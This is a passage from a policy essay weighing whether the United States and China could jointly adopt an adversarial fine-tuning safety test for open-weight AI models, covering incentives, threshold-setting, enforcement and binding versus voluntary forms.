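The EU is the furthest along, since its Code of Practice already lists fine-tuning among suitable test methods. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. The EU could therefore ask for adversarial fine-tuning without passing a new law, at least from companies that have signed the Code. Its leverage over a Chinese developer that only posts model weights online is less certain.

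Many other countries have no leading AI developer of their own. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build leading models from scratch, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They will adapt open models to their own languages and laws, and a strict test could block the release of the best ones.

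The same countries are exposed if a dangerous model is released. The House committees cite public reports that in September and October an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An agreement between the United States and China would affect which models South Korea gets and which attacks its banks face, without giving it a vote. Joint tests like those Singapore has led would give smaller countries at least some say in how models are tested.

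### Would it help if both countries published frontier models?

Hedlin argues that governments would accept such a test. If the United States and China both publish frontier open-weight models, both give something up under a common safety standard, and their commitments are comparable. But if the United States proposes limits while it has no open models powerful enough to be affected, China may see the proposal as a pretext for holding back its AI industry.

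A simple model shows when this argument works. Suppose a test would block n dangerous open models, and one country would have published k of them. Blocking a model makes every country safer by s, whoever made it, because attackers anywhere can download it. The country that made it also loses c in sales and influence. The agreement is then worth this much to that country:

V = n × s − k × c

The country benefits if s/c is greater than k/n, its share of the blocked models. Take four dangerous models, with s at 3 and c at 5:

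| Who would have published the four models | Value to China | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| China all four | 12 − 20 = −8 | 12 |
| Each country two | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 10 = 2 |

If all four models are Chinese, China refuses the test even though the two countries together would gain 4. If each country has two models, the total gain is still 4 and both can accept. Hedlin's point holds here because dividing the models more equally spreads the burden.

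But with the same numbers, either country could gain by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. If China publishes one of its two models and the United States publishes nothing, China gains 5 and loses 3, which raises its total from 2 to 4, while the American total falls to −1. So although having comparable models can make an agreement worth signing, each country may still have a reason to break it.

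Publishing weights is very visible, so an open breach would be easier to spot than a false pass. The other country would know about a breach within hours and could release its own blocked models in response. If the agreement then collapsed for good, China would have gained an extra 2 once and lost 2 in every later round, so it would benefit from cheating only if it expected the agreement to end soon anyway.

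The model leaves out the advantage of being first. Companies that build products on one open model may be slow to switch, so c could be far higher for the first release than for the fifth. If c is 6 or more, neither country gains from the agreement, even with an equal split. Announcing a start date in advance would also lead developers to rush out models before it, unless the rule covered every model whose weights were still private on the day of the announcement.

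Hedlin's remedy has its own risk, because the United States would have to publish more powerful open models in order to negotiate limits on them. To reduce this risk, he proposes that the government promise a fixed sum, tens of billions of dollars in total, to American developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety. An adversarial fine-tuning test would work well as one of the safety criteria. A developer that failed would lose the payment but keep its right to publish, which would avoid much of the legal difficulty of a ban.

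Some cooperation doesn't require equal models. Hedlin compares sharing AI safety methods to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Governments could share testing methods in a similar way, though these methods reveal something about how to make a model dangerous.

### Who would set the threshold?

Under the American order, the director of the NSA sets the threshold for hacking ability, using classified benchmarks. This is reasonable for a domestic programme, since the agency knows a lot about real attacks. But China would hardly let an American intelligence agency use a test it can't see to decide which Chinese models may be published, and the United States wouldn't accept a secret Chinese threshold either.

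The countries may also disagree openly about where to set the ceiling. In mid-2026, a low ceiling for hacking ability would have blocked mainly Chinese releases, because Kimi K3 and then GLM-5.3 were ahead of the other open models. A ceiling just above GLM-5.3 would not yet have blocked any release. Each government could defend its preferred ceiling on technical grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was chosen for safety or commercial advantage.

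The two countries would find it easier to agree on a threshold before either has a model close to it, because neither would yet know whom it would hurt. It may be too late for this in hacking, but there may still be time in biology, although the published evidence on recent open models is limited. Alternatively, they could agree only on the test and how to report scores, and let each government choose its own threshold.

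### Can a pass justify something irreversible?

A critic of open weights might reject the test altogether, because a tester's best score is only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. On this view, a pass can never justify publication, and an official certificate would make people feel safer than they should.

The strength of this point depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing. In the earlier invented example, where half of all models are dangerous, a model that passes the better test still has a 17 percent chance of being dangerous. If only one in 20 were dangerous, that chance would be about 1 percent.

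Suppose a dangerous release does ten times as much harm as a harmless one does good. If a release has a 17 percent chance of being dangerous, the expected harm is about twice the expected benefit, so a government should refuse it. At 1 percent, the expected benefit is about ten times the expected harm, so the government should allow it. But if the harm could be 1,000 times the benefit, as it might be with a pandemic, even a 1 percent chance is far too high.

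The critic is therefore right about models near the threshold in biology, where a pass should probably not be enough. The objection is weaker for most other models, because developers already publish them, usually without reporting any such test, and refusing to test them would not stop the releases. A certificate with the kind of limits Qi and colleagues recommend would reduce the false comfort.

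### The case against making it mandatory

Supporters of open weights also have serious objections. Delay and expense hurt small developers more than large ones, and Hedlin reports that some open-weight companies already struggle to raise money because they give their product away. A cheap screening test would spare most small developers that delay and expense. But the developers whose models came close to the threshold would be the most promising competitors to the big closed companies, and a slow regulator could seriously harm them.

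Many also argue that a mandatory American test would hand the market to China. According to Just Security, restricting American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress, and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This argument is persuasive against a strict rule that the United States adopts alone, but much weaker against a common test, which Chinese models would also face. It is weaker still against a rule that blocks only the few models above a high ceiling.

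Others doubt that anyone could enforce the rule. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law.

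Each is partly right, and the model's size matters. Few attackers own the hardware to run a model as large as Inkling, so blocking access to rented servers would hinder many of them. But they could run the smaller gpt-oss model at home, where no cloud company would notice. Enforcement works best before publication, when one company still holds the only copies.

Another objection is that safety testing is pointless for open models because anyone can remove the guardrails. But an adversarial fine-tuning test doesn't rely on guardrails, because the tester removes them first. MacCarthy answers instead that people can also remove guardrails from closed models by fine-tuning. This isn't very convincing, because a closed model's developer controls the fine-tuning service and can shut it off.

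The most serious objection is that whoever can block a publication can also favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Conner worries that the present American system allows this. An American licensing requirement might also be challenged under the First Amendment, because publishing weights partly resembles publishing research, though the courts may decide that weights are not protected speech. Public criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce the danger of abuse. A government that wants to keep its criteria secret should not be allowed to make the test mandatory.

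### Binding rule, parallel rules or voluntary norm

The test could enter policy in at least three forms:

| | Binding agreement | Parallel national rules | Voluntary norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | Either government, under a shared rule | Each government, for its own developers | The developer |
| What has to exist first | A treaty and an agreed threshold | A law in each country and a shared test method | A published method that companies accept |
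| Main weakness | Neither government has shown that it wants one | The laxest country decides what attackers can download | Companies can drop the test when it becomes costly |

A binding agreement would protect people best if the US and China both kept to it, but it is the least likely option. Trump opposes global rules, and his own order disclaims any power to require a licence. China has asked for coordination but has not offered to let a foreign government block a Chinese release.

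MacCarthy suggests that the United States use access to its market as leverage by requiring every model sold or used there, open or closed, American or foreign, to comply with its safety rules. He argues that exempting open models removes an incentive for China to cooperate. This leverage was weak while Chinese companies released their models for free and earned little from American users. It will grow if they start charging large customers, as the House committees expect.

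Such a condition would have to apply to the company and not only to the model. If the United States banned a model that had failed, Americans would lose access to it, but attackers could still download it elsewhere. The threat of losing the American market for all its products would give a developer a reason not to publish a failing model. It would do little to deter a company with few American customers.

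Parallel national rules would require less of both sides. Each government would test its own developers' models using a method they had developed together, publish the scores and apply its own threshold. The United States could start by bringing open models into its existing framework, and China could make the test part of any limits it sets on overseas access to its best models. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would be a sensible place to develop the method. MacCarthy thinks cooperation with China can last where the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical".

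The drawback is that weights cross borders. If one government blocks models that score 60 or higher and the other blocks only those that score 70 or higher, attackers everywhere can download a model that scores 69. Still, both governments would see the difference in the published scores and could argue about it with evidence, which they can't do now.

A voluntary norm could begin soonest, because companies on both sides have already accepted the principle. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have reported such tests, and Z.AI has endorsed a framework that calls them necessary. But OpenAI and Thinking Machines both concluded that they could release their models, so neither had to choose between following the norm and releasing a product. A company whose best model failed might find reasons to question the method, particularly if a rival was about to release a similar model.

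For that reason, a voluntary norm is more useful as preparation than as protection. Several companies would produce comparable results, and governments could see how much the scores vary between testers. Z.AI could help a good deal by publishing a full fine-tuning study of its next model, including the scores, before it releases the weights.
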